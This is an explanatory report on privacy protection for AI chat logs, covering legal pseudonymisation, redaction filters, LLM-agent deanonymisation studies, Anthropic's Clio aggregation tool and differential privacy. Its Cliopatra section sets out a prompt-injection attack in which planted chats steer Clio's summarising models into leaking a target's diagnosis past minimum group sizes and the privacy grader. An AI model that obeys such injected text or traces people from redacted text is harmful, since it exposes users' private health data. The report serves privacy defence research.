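In September 2025 the Court decided whether the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. As Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between nuance and caution*, the SRB had filtered and generalised the comments and given each one a code so that it could later prove it had considered them all. Deloitte never received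 the registration data that linked the comments to people. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the comments related to their authors because a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it. They remained personal data for the SRB, which could match them with names. But pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", so the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte.

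In the full judgment, the Court set two conditions for that. Deloitte must be unable to undo the protective measures while it handles the comments, and the measures must stop it from identifying the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information. The Court didn't decide whether these conditions were met and sent the rest of the case back to the lower court. But it ruled that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them.

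The judgment would have several consequences if the provider of the hospital's assistant masked the names in 10,000 conversations, kept the originals, and sent the masked copies to a contractor whose staff grade the answers.

1. For the provider, the masked copies are personal data because it can match them with the originals. It needs a legal basis for sharing them and, since they concern patients, an exception for health data.
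2. The provider must tell the people whose data it collects that contractors may receive it. Masking the names first does not remove this duty.
3. For the contractor, the copies are not personal data only if its staff can't get at the originals and can't identify anyone from the text, including by searching the web.
4. If the contractor passes the copies to a company that knows more about the patients, such as an insurer, they are personal data for that transfer and for the insurer.

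The contractor's position is weaker than Deloitte's because it receives whole conversations about individual patients, whereas Deloitte received generalised comments on a single subject. A contract that forbids staff to look people up is useful but probably not enough. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Anonymous to whom?*, reports that the EDPB warns controllers against relying on a holder's "lack of motivation" to identify people, since motives are hard to prove and can change.

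Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. The EDPB would test whether anyone can isolate one person's record, link it to other records, or draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, so the final wording may differ.

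The European Commission also tried to settle the matter in legislation with its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data in response to the judgment. The Council's draft of February 2026 removed that change, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). noyb's warning about a narrower definition therefore seems to apply to the Commission's text rather than the Council's.

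### How automatic redaction works

Older redaction tools use fixed patterns, which can find an email address by its format but can't distinguish a patient named Rose from the flower. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, uses a small language model that takes context into account. Anyone can download it, and it runs on a laptop, so a hospital could redact its logs without sending them anywhere. OpenAI uses a version adapted to its own data.

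OpenAI (2026) describes the process in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the filter.

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. For each token, the model looks at up to 128 tokens on either side. If "was discharged on Tuesday" follows "Rose", Rose is probably a person.
3. The model gives each token a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means that the token is not a personal detail. The other 32 combine the eight categories in the table below with four positions: the beginning, middle or end of an item, or a complete item.
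4. A decoding procedure picks the most probable sequence of labels that is valid as a whole. A name can't end before it has begun, for instance. This makes the filter less likely to mask only half of an address.
5. Other software replaces each item with a placeholder such as "private person", deletes it, or substitutes a code.

Operators can adjust the decoding so that the filter masks more text and misses less, or the reverse.

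OpenAI tested how much the filter depends on context, using sets of about 1,200 artificial English examples each. In one set, a clue such as "this is my home landline number" came just before the personal detail. In another set, the detail appeared alone. The table shows the recall, the share of personal details that the filter found.

| Category | What it covers | With a clue | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
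| Email | Personal email addresses | 100% | 96% |
| Person | Names of private individuals, and usernames that identify them | 99% | 89% |
| Web address | Web or IP addresses that identify a private person or are meant for a private audience | 94% | 84% |
| Account number | Card, bank and other account numbers | 100% | 80% |
| Secret | Passwords, software access keys and other credentials | 71% | 36% |
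| Phone | Phone numbers of private individuals | 92% | 32% |
| Date | Birth dates and other dates that identify a private person | 89% | 22% |
| Address | Places associated with a private person | 41% | 21% |
| All categories | | 86% | 58% |

The filter does much better on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of artificial texts in six languages. It found 98% of the personal details there, and its precision, the share of masked text that was personal, was 94%. Some apparent false alarms were personal details that the benchmark had failed to label, and precision rose to 97% when OpenAI excluded them.

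On artificial medical consultations and legal questions, the filter's recall was 80% and its precision only 41%. Precision was low partly because the dataset defines personal data more narrowly than the filter does, counting only details about the person asking the question. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, both figures rose to 96%. A hospital would therefore have to label some of its own letters and train the filter on them before relying on it.

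Small error rates also add up. If each discharge letter contains ten identifying items and the filter catches each item 98% of the time, at least one item gets through in 18% of letters. If the filter catches each item 80% of the time, at least one gets through in 89% of letters.

OpenAI describes the filter as an aid and "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". It may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions. It found only 67% of details when people spelled out digits as words. It also struggles when a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. OpenAI trained the filter to focus on personal identifiers and often to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person, so even a perfect run would leave a patient's job and illness in the text.

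### Project Lily

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media used leaked internal documents to report on a project in which people read redacted ChatGPT conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users. The aim is to improve the replies, for instance by making them less flattering. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes the project as separate from the manual checks for dangerous conversations.

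The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs the conversations through its filter first. But IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that each conversation comes with a "user memories summary", an overview of the user's earlier interactions with ChatGPT that can include personal context and sometimes a location. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

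OpenAI told 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in shorter conversations. This fits the results in the model card, since a short message contains few clues. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, OpenAI didn't answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website that mentions human review to "improve model performance".

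The setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT and off for business and education accounts. Switching it off doesn't protect earlier conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review to improve Claude only for users who have opted in through a setting.

The memory summary is probably a bigger privacy problem than an occasional missed phone number. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found that about 65% of memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But a summary brings together facts that the user mentioned months apart, and a combination of harmless facts may fit only one person. A reviewer who reads one conversation about a rash learns little about the user, but may learn much more if a summary also gives the user's town, employer and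 hobbies. The summary also makes it harder to argue that the contractors hold no personal data.

### An example with three details

Suppose a nurse asks for a discharge letter for Ana Ferreira, born on 4 May 1984. The nurse adds that Ferreira is a vet who moved from Portugal two years ago and coaches a girls' rowing team, and asks for the letter to explain how to fit dialysis around early training. The software masks the name and birth date and leaves everything else.

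The hospital serves a region of 200,000 people, 120 of whom are vets (all figures are invented). If one vet in 20 came from abroad recently, about six people fit both details. If one adult in 500 coaches junior rowing, the expected number of other vets who fit all three details is 119 × 1/20 × 1/500, or about 0.01. The patient is almost certainly the only one. Vets may be more likely than other people to coach a sport, but even if they were ten times as likely to coach rowing, the expected number would be only about 0.1.

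A reader can then find her name by comparing the staff pages of the region's veterinary practices with the rowing club's list of coaches, and learn that she is on dialysis. To prevent this, the software would have to mask her job, her move or her hobby, but none of these is in the filter's eight categories.

### Tracing redacted text to people

This kind of identification predates language models. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth alone single out about 87% of Americans. Tracing someone through ordinary prose used to take a skilled investigator hours, but a language model with web search can now do it in minutes.

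In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI system had asked professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. One model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and another searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the seven matches with the highest rating by hand and accepted six. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

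Li reported the results to Anthropic and suggested taking the dataset down. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the publication of the raw transcripts and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, whose identities were already known because they had linked their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and usernames, the agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from Anthropic's interviews, although the researchers had only their own judgment to tell whether those matches were right.

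People who link their real profile aren't trying to hide, so the success rate for careful users would probably be lower, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. But they also found that users are much easier to match when there is more text to compare. Across Reddit film forums, at 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Storing months of a user's conversations under one code therefore exposes the user more than giving each conversation a new code.

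*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how much redaction helps by asking 15 configurations of language models to identify real people from 822 artificial interviews generated from public facts about them. The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models still identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. When six of the strongest configurations marked an answer as high-confidence, it was correct 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker would know which names to trust.

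Wen and Li then tried several ways of protecting 143 of the interviews.

| Protection | Characters changed | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Masking names and similar items with Presidio, a standard Microsoft tool | 0.42% | 62% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 46% |
| Masking passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35% |
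| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34% |

After the standard masking, at least one configuration still identified 85% of the people. That figure doesn't apply to users in general, because Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews from those that at least one configuration had already solved, and all of them concerned people with public web pages. In Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li found 43 matches that they considered verified, or 3.4%, which is a better guide to how many ordinary people a stranger could trace. A colleague or neighbour could trace more, because they know things that aren't online.

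Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone, which cut the average to 22%. But some models still found the name while searching and left it out of the answer. A contractor's employee could also use a model without that instruction.

These attacks cost a few dollars and take a few minutes. That is hardly a disproportionate effort under the legal test, so a provider would struggle to show that redacted free text is anonymous to a contractor with internet access. Redaction is still worth doing because it stops a reviewer from recognising a name by accident and makes a leaked log less useful. But the provider should protect the redacted log as personal data.

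Stronger protection also makes the text less useful. For example, if the software replaced a patient's illness with a different one, the false detail would ruin any study of drug doses. Anthropic's summarising tool Clio avoids part of this problem by removing identifying details from summaries rather than from the conversations.

### What redaction does to the four hospital cases

Redaction does not weaken automatic detection if a classifier processes the original text and the software masks only the copy that people see. If the software instead masks the text before storing it and discards the original, every later check can use only the masked text.

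The evidence of the leak is the destination and size of the upload. The filter should leave the address of a public file-conversion service visible, but it may mask the private link to the uploaded file, which the hospital needs to get the file deleted. Several hundred "private person" placeholders in one upload show that patient records left the hospital, but not whose they were. The hospital can then look up the patients in its own appointment system. Redacting the log does not protect the records already uploaded.

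In the attack over forty sessions, the technical questions contain few personal details, so they stay readable. But the filter masks usernames, passwords and private IP addresses, which a security team would want to compare. The hospital can keep the sessions linked by always replacing the same value with the same code. The log is then pseudonymised, and the real radiographer's questions are linked in the same way as the attacker's.

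Redaction is the best fit for investigating the decline in dose advice, because the pharmacists don't need names. Age can affect the dose, so the software should record an age band before masking each birth date. Someone also has to check that the filter doesn't mislabel test results as account numbers, since these errors would distort the comparison.

The filter would mask the threatened colleague's name, so the hospital couldn't tell from the redacted text whom to protect. The classifier can detect the threat with or without the name, but the person who responds to the alert needs the original text.

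## Reporting on groups of conversations

A redacted conversation is still one person's conversation, so a reader can look for the person who fits its details. Aggregation makes that harder by reporting only on groups. For example, the hospital's security manager might learn that 140 staff asked for help with discharge letters last week, without seeing any of the letters. Li had a separate transcript for each scientist in the interviews Anthropic released, and she told Northeastern Global News (2026) that she had her first results within a day of the release. A list of topics with counts would have given her far less to search for.

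Software still has to read every conversation to assign it to a group. Aggregation protects people's privacy from the report's readers, but the company that runs the software still needs a legal basis for processing the full text.

The simplest aggregate reports are counts, such as the number of failed requests per night. Counts cover only what somebody chose to measure beforehand. Language models can also sort conversations by subject and describe groups that nobody had defined, which helps find unexpected kinds of misuse.

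### How Clio works

Tamkin and colleagues presented Clio, Anthropic's tool for this kind of analysis, in December 2024, and Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The following example shows how it would process the nurse's request for a discharge letter for Ana Ferreira, the vet who moved from Portugal, coaches rowing and is on dialysis.

1. Software takes a random sample of conversations. An analyst can have a model narrow the sample to one subject, such as elections.
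2. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. One facet describes the user's request in at most two sentences, and Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all proper nouns. Ferreira's letter might become "The user asked for a discharge letter that explains how to fit dialysis around sports training."
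3. Another model turns each description into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle.
5. Software drops every group that has too few conversations or too few accounts. Counting accounts matters because one busy user could otherwise fill a group alone.
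6. A larger model reads 50 descriptions from a group and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that it can tell what sets the group apart. It writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence summary, again without private details.
7. Another model grades each title and summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and software removes those with a grade of 1 or 2.

Only the model in step 2 reads whole conversations, apart from the optional model that narrows the sample in step 1. Finally, Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and open the ones that interest them. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, the hospital's 6,000 conversations a day would cost about $3 a day.

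The table shows the privacy grades with invented titles from the hospital.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could identify one person or a few | Write a letter for the vet who coaches rowing |
| 2 | Could identify a particular organisation or community | Plan shifts for the dialysis unit at St Anne's |
| 3 | Might narrow the search to a few thousand people | Explain clinic hours to residents of one named town |
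| 4 | Could identify someone only with a lot of context | Plan meals for hospital staff on night shifts |
| 5 | Contains no identifying details | Write discharge letters for dialysis patients |

The grade measures how easily a reader could identify someone, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. In Anthropic's examples for the grading model, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5. That grade makes sense if the group is large and the reader knows nothing about its members.

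Tamkin and colleagues thought formal mathematical guarantees were hard to apply to written descriptions, so they used several imperfect layers of protection, expecting that if one missed a private detail, another would usually catch it.

### Anthropic's own tests

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues had a model grade 5,000 real conversations at different stages. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information (a grade of 1 or 2), compared with about 1.5% after step 2. Almost all the finished group summaries got a 5, and the few others got a 4.

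These results depend on the grading model, which was correct on 98% of 1,237 test examples. But Tamkin and colleagues made the unsafe examples by inserting fictional private details, such as names and addresses, into safe summaries. The test is therefore weaker evidence that the grader would notice when several harmless-looking facts together identify one person.

Tamkin and colleagues also checked Clio's accuracy. Reviewers compared 200 descriptions with the original conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation. To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio placed 94% under the right subject, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

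Accuracy fell to 84% on artificial chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness explains some of the drop, because Claude described harmful chats less well and wrote poorer test chats about them. Some of the harmful subjects also overlapped. The method's accuracy when used to look for misuse is likely to be closer to 84%.

### Safety investigations keep a link to accounts

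Anthropic runs two versions of Clio. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff who use the research version see only general patterns and have no access to conversations. The version for safety work can link results to individual accounts, and a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

The safety version also omits the minimum group sizes and the privacy grading because, Tamkin and colleagues explain, Anthropic needs to find and act against accounts that break its rules. Users' privacy in this version depends mainly on who has access. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts for falling into a particular group. Designated staff review the conversations first, as they did with the spam network that no single conversation revealed.

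Clio helped find two other kinds of coordinated abuse. In one, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. In the other, a few accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude. Some of these users varied their format enough to evade a simple search for repeated text, but Clio still put their conversations together because it groups them by meaning.

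Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what to look for. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations in which Claude used one. Before that year's US elections, it had a model pick out conversations about politics and voting, and staff then examined the resulting groups. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

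Clio can also reveal errors in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers were often wrong. They flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs, probably because CVs contain many personal details, and *Dungeons & Dragons* players who listed their characters' weapons. They often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text. This use of Clio could work without linking conversations to accounts, because the aim is to correct the classifier.

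Usage data is sometimes linked to individuals for reasons unrelated to misuse. Anthropic tells participants in its AI-run interviews that it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude use. For a survey on work, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers to usage data through the same privacy-preserving system. The published results describe groups, but producing them requires matching each participant with an account.

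### Minimum group sizes

A minimum group size is based on k-anonymity, a rule that each person in a published dataset must look the same as at least k − 1 others. If 25 people asked about dialysis, a reader can't tell which of them asked what. But a report on a large group can still expose one of its members.

The size of a group does little to protect personal data if the group's summary quotes its conversations. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in most of them. Software sorted the conversations into 54 groups and described each group by quoting examples. The descriptions exposed planted text from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

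Mehta then set a minimum of 25 conversations per group and had software mask anything that looked like an identifier. All 32 groups that remained contained planted text, but none of it appeared in the report. The masking must have been the main reason, because only two of the original groups with planted text had not leaked any. If the groups were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked without masking. The test somewhat favoured the masking, because Mehta wrote some of its patterns to match the planted text and counted only exact copies as leaks. A drawback of the minimum size was that it removed 41% of the groups from the report.

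A reader can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example in which a report on 100 conversations states that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. The software suppressed the high-frustration category, but it must contain one conversation. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. That could happen more easily at a hospital, because colleagues know who was on duty.

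Knowing that someone is in a group can reveal private information about them. If everyone in a group of 200 has the same illness, anyone who knows that a colleague is in the group knows the colleague has that illness. An attacker can also add their own conversations to a group so that it reaches the minimum size with only one other person in it.

### The Cliopatra attack

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such padding on a local copy of Clio. Their attacker wants to learn one person's illness and knows that person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend. The attacker also has a list of 47 possible diseases and can open accounts, send chats and read the published summaries.

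To test a three-part attack, the researchers invented 100 patients and wrote a realistic medical chat for each with the help of a language model. In each run, they mixed one of these chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection.

1. The attacker sends chats that resemble the patient's probable question, so that the software puts them all in the same group.
2. The number of planted chats is one below the minimum group size. If the patient's chat joins them, the group is just large enough for Clio to report it. Otherwise Clio drops the group.
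3. The planted chats contain text that the models mistake for instructions, a technique called prompt injection. It makes the models carry medical details through to the summary, where the attacker reads the diagnosis.

The researchers repeated the experiment with four families of models. The attacker gave no answer when no summary matched the patient.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
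|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The widely quoted figure of 65% comes from Qwen, while Anthropic runs Clio on Claude, with instructions it wrote for that model. The 17% result is still serious because the attacker could rely on every answer. A strong language model given only the age, gender and symptom guessed the right disease for 22% of patients, but it couldn't identify which guesses were right.

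The attack gets harder as the dataset grows, because the patient's chat is more likely to end up in some other group. With Claude, and with an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on 26% of patients among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers it gave were still all correct. Anthropic's published studies use 250,000 conversations or more, so the rate there would probably be lower. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy has to hold for every person in a dataset, including unusual ones, so a low average rate is not enough.

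Clio's automated privacy check did nothing to stop the attack. Across the four families, an attacker who knew five symptoms extracted diagnoses from 163 groups. The grading model rejected none of these groups and gave 58% the top grade. Using a stronger model as the grader didn't help. The grader's stated reasons were that the summaries named nobody and that ages, genders and symptoms are common. That is defensible on the scale it was given, which measures whether a stranger could identify someone from the text, but the attacker already knows who the person is and wants only the diagnosis.

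Annamalai and colleagues argue that Clio's claim to preserve privacy covers much more than names and other identifiers, in reply to the possible objection that Anthropic never promised to hide illnesses. They also attacked chats in which a user gives the assistant a software access key, which is private by any definition, and recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. That test favoured the attacker, because the invented users had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

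A person who checks the summaries before publication might notice one that describes a single patient, so the researchers built a disguised version of the attack. Its summary looks like a harmless request for help with a research paper, and only the attacker knows what it means. With Claude, the disguised version worked on 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the undisguised one.

Before publishing, Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt that filters will be enough without a formal privacy guarantee. Their attack was much less reliable against Urania, a similar system that adds differential privacy.

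In *Research highlight*, a comment on the attack, the privacy consultant Ted pointed out that experts have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against planted data. Ted criticised Anthropic for presenting Clio's design as inherently private without saying which attackers it could withstand, but thought Clio might be safe enough in practice because Anthropic analysed only a sample of conversations and was not sharing the data publicly. By the end of August 2026, however, Anthropic was publishing whole sets of group summaries.

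### Outside researchers and the audit

Anthropic publishes regular reports based on the method. For its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work, Anthropic (2026) studied conversations from 5 to 12 February. By June, Anthropic was sampling some conversations every day, which reveals daily and hourly patterns. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have published studies using related methods. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system assigns conversations to fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed categories leave no free text that could contain private details, although planted chats could still inflate the counts.

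In all these studies, the company chooses the questions and decides what to publish. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain they have no independent source to check the results against.

Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies. They were laboratories at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions, tried them on the public WildChat dataset and received only summaries and counts for groups of conversations. Anthropic's staff read every summary first and removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards. The researchers could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from checks on privacy,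 misuse, confidential information and accuracy. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

The pilot also showed that an analysis is hard to correct when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. Some questions that worked on WildChat, which contains more casual chats, produced misleading groups on Claude's real traffic. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them.

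The appendix to the pilot describes several other errors. If the model is asked what went wrong in a conversation and cannot give an answer such as "nothing", it will find a fault in every conversation. The summaries also tend to exaggerate, and can describe a correct answer given without caveats as "overconfidence". Running the analysis twice on the same data produces different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and the written summaries only to understand what each category contains.

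Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London audit the summaries. They had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and a document listing the attacks Anthropic wanted to prevent. They could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source program because the group's summary had kept some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since it identified no person or organisation, but plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and make the summaries less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

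The audit did not test the Cliopatra attack. The auditors worked from finished summaries, so they could not plant conversations. Anthropic's document describes the attack as possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. An attacker would not know the researchers' questions or the dates of the sample, which Anthropic publishes only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample and get past automated and human review.

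Sampling makes the attack harder and less likely to succeed. Suppose users have 100 million conversations during the period and Anthropic samples 250,000 of them, or one in 400. To get about 49 planted conversations into the sample, the attacker would have to send nearly 20,000. The target's conversation would have only a one in 400 chance of being sampled. If the attack then worked on 2% of sampled targets, about one attempt in 20,000 would succeed. A target who discussed the same illness in many conversations would be more likely to appear in the sample.

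Annamalai and colleagues answer that the pilot gives outsiders both a reason and a better opportunity to attempt an attack. Researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's questions in advance. They might also guess the dates, since Anthropic chose METR's sample to cover the release of a new model. On the number of conversations, the paper cites Anthropic's own reports of malicious users who operate on that scale. Annamalai and colleagues think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

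Both sides agree the attack is possible but disagree on how unlikely it has to be before a company may call its data private. For published data, the researchers have the better argument, because Anthropic can't withdraw a summary once people have copied it. Anthropic also could have tested the attack by planting its own conversations in a trial run.

### Aggregation in the four hospital cases

The results in the Clio paper and the outside researchers' pilot exclude business customers, so they would not cover the hospital's conversations. But the hospital could run the same method on its own logs, with a minimum of 25 accounts per group. It would probably analyse every conversation, so sampling would no longer protect anyone. However, the hospital issues the logins itself, so an inquisitive employee with one account could not easily get more to bring a group up to the minimum.

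Aggregation is best suited to detecting the decline in dose advice. A list of topics would not reveal it, since staff ask about the same drugs before and after the update. The hospital needs to have the same question answered about every conversation involving a kidney patient, such as whether the recommended dose exceeds the one in its reference table, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer. Software then counts each day's answers.

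As an invented example, suppose there are 40 such conversations a day and the share of excessive doses rises from 6% to 9% after the update. After a week, the hospital would compare about 17 cases in 280 with 25 in 280, a difference that chance could easily produce. After a month, it would compare 72 in 1,200 with 108 in 1,200, a difference that would rarely happen by chance. The hospital could notice the change without knowing which patients were involved.

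But the minimum group size can hide the cause. If the 1,200 conversations concern 60 drugs, each drug has about 20 conversations, and the software would suppress all 60 groups. The pharmacists could combine related drugs, but that might obscure a fault that affects only one. They should also check a few answers against the original conversations, because Tamkin and colleagues tested how accurately Clio identifies topics, not how accurately it judges the quality of advice.

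The leak involves only one conversation, which would be described as something like "The user asked for help sorting a spreadsheet" and placed in a large, harmless group. The hospital could have software record whether the agent uploaded a file to an outside address, but a count of one would fall below the minimum. Aggregation would help only if dozens of clerks' requests led to similar uploads.

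The attack over forty sessions comes from a single account, so if its questions formed their own group, the minimum number of accounts would remove that group. A version without minimums, like the one Anthropic uses for safety work, would keep it. But the questions differ from one another and resemble those of the hospital's own computer staff, so they would probably be scattered among several ordinary groups. The networks that Anthropic caught were easier to find because many accounts were making nearly the same request. The hospital could instead summarise all of each account's sessions together, which might well expose the attacker but would also give the security team a profile of every employee, including the real radiographer.

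Clio's first model would detect the porter's threat, since it rates how concerning each conversation is and Anthropic's instructions give explicit threats of violence as an example of the highest rating. The report would still omit the conversation, because it is the only one of its kind and each group must reach a minimum size. The hospital could send every conversation with the highest rating straight to the duty officer, before any grouping. It would have to rate conversations as they arrive, because a weekly report might come out after the colleague's Friday shift.

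## Differential privacy and the problem of rare events

The Cliopatra attack worked because a single patient's conversation determined whether Clio published a group. Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation or person can affect the results, usually by adding random noise to numbers before anyone sees them. It protects published statistics better than redaction or minimum group sizes do, but it works by making single cases hard to see, and some safety monitoring has to find them.

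### The definition

Take two copies of the hospital's log that are identical except that one contains the conversation about Ana Ferreira and the other doesn't. A procedure is differentially private if it would produce any given report with nearly the same probability from either copy. A reader of the report then learns almost nothing about whether her conversation was in the log, or what it contained. As a formula:

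Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the procedure, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, and E is any set of possible reports. The limit applies in both directions, because either dataset can be D.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, call e^ε the risk multiplier. Suppose Ferreira fears that an insurer will work out her illness from the report. With ε = 0.1, including her conversation makes that at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without her conversation. With ε = 1 the multiplier is about 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

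The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. A company that published one conversation in full, picked at random from a million, would satisfy the formula with a δ of one in a million. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

Redaction and minimum group sizes protect people only as long as the attacker doesn't know too much. *PCOR* (2021), a paper on publishing unusual records, points out that differential privacy's limit on leakage holds even if the attacker has other information about the data, and that it covers the total leakage from several reports. An attacker who planted all but one of the conversations in a group would still face the same limit. Two reports with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2. A language model can also rewrite a protected result as prose without weakening the protection, provided it sees nothing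 else from the log.

Like minimum group sizes, differential privacy covers only what the company publishes, so its staff could still read the conversations. Readers can still learn general facts. If a report shows that a drug damages kidneys, they may draw conclusions about a patient who takes it, whether or not she was in the data.

### A count worked by hand

Suppose 400 of Monday's conversations concerned discharge letters, and the hospital wants to publish that number with ε = 1. The software adds noise to the count, a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the distribution, which determines how large the noise tends to be, is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε. Adding or removing one conversation changes the count by at most 1, so the scale is 1 ÷ 1 = 1.

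With a scale of 1, the noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t), so it stays between −3 and 3 in 95% of cases. The published number will usually lie between 397 and 403, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

Suppose the software counts uploads to unapproved web addresses, and the true number is either 0 or 1. It adds noise and publishes 1.4. The noise was 0.4 if there was an upload and 1.4 if there wasn't, and noise of 0.4 is 2.7 times as likely as noise of 1.4. That ratio is the strongest evidence ε = 1 allows.

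The hospital could raise an alarm whenever the published number exceeds 0.5. This would catch 70% of single uploads, but it would also raise a false alarm on 30% of days with no upload. To cut false alarms to one day in 1,000, the hospital would have to raise the threshold to about 6.2, which would catch only one in 370 single uploads.

### One user with forty conversations

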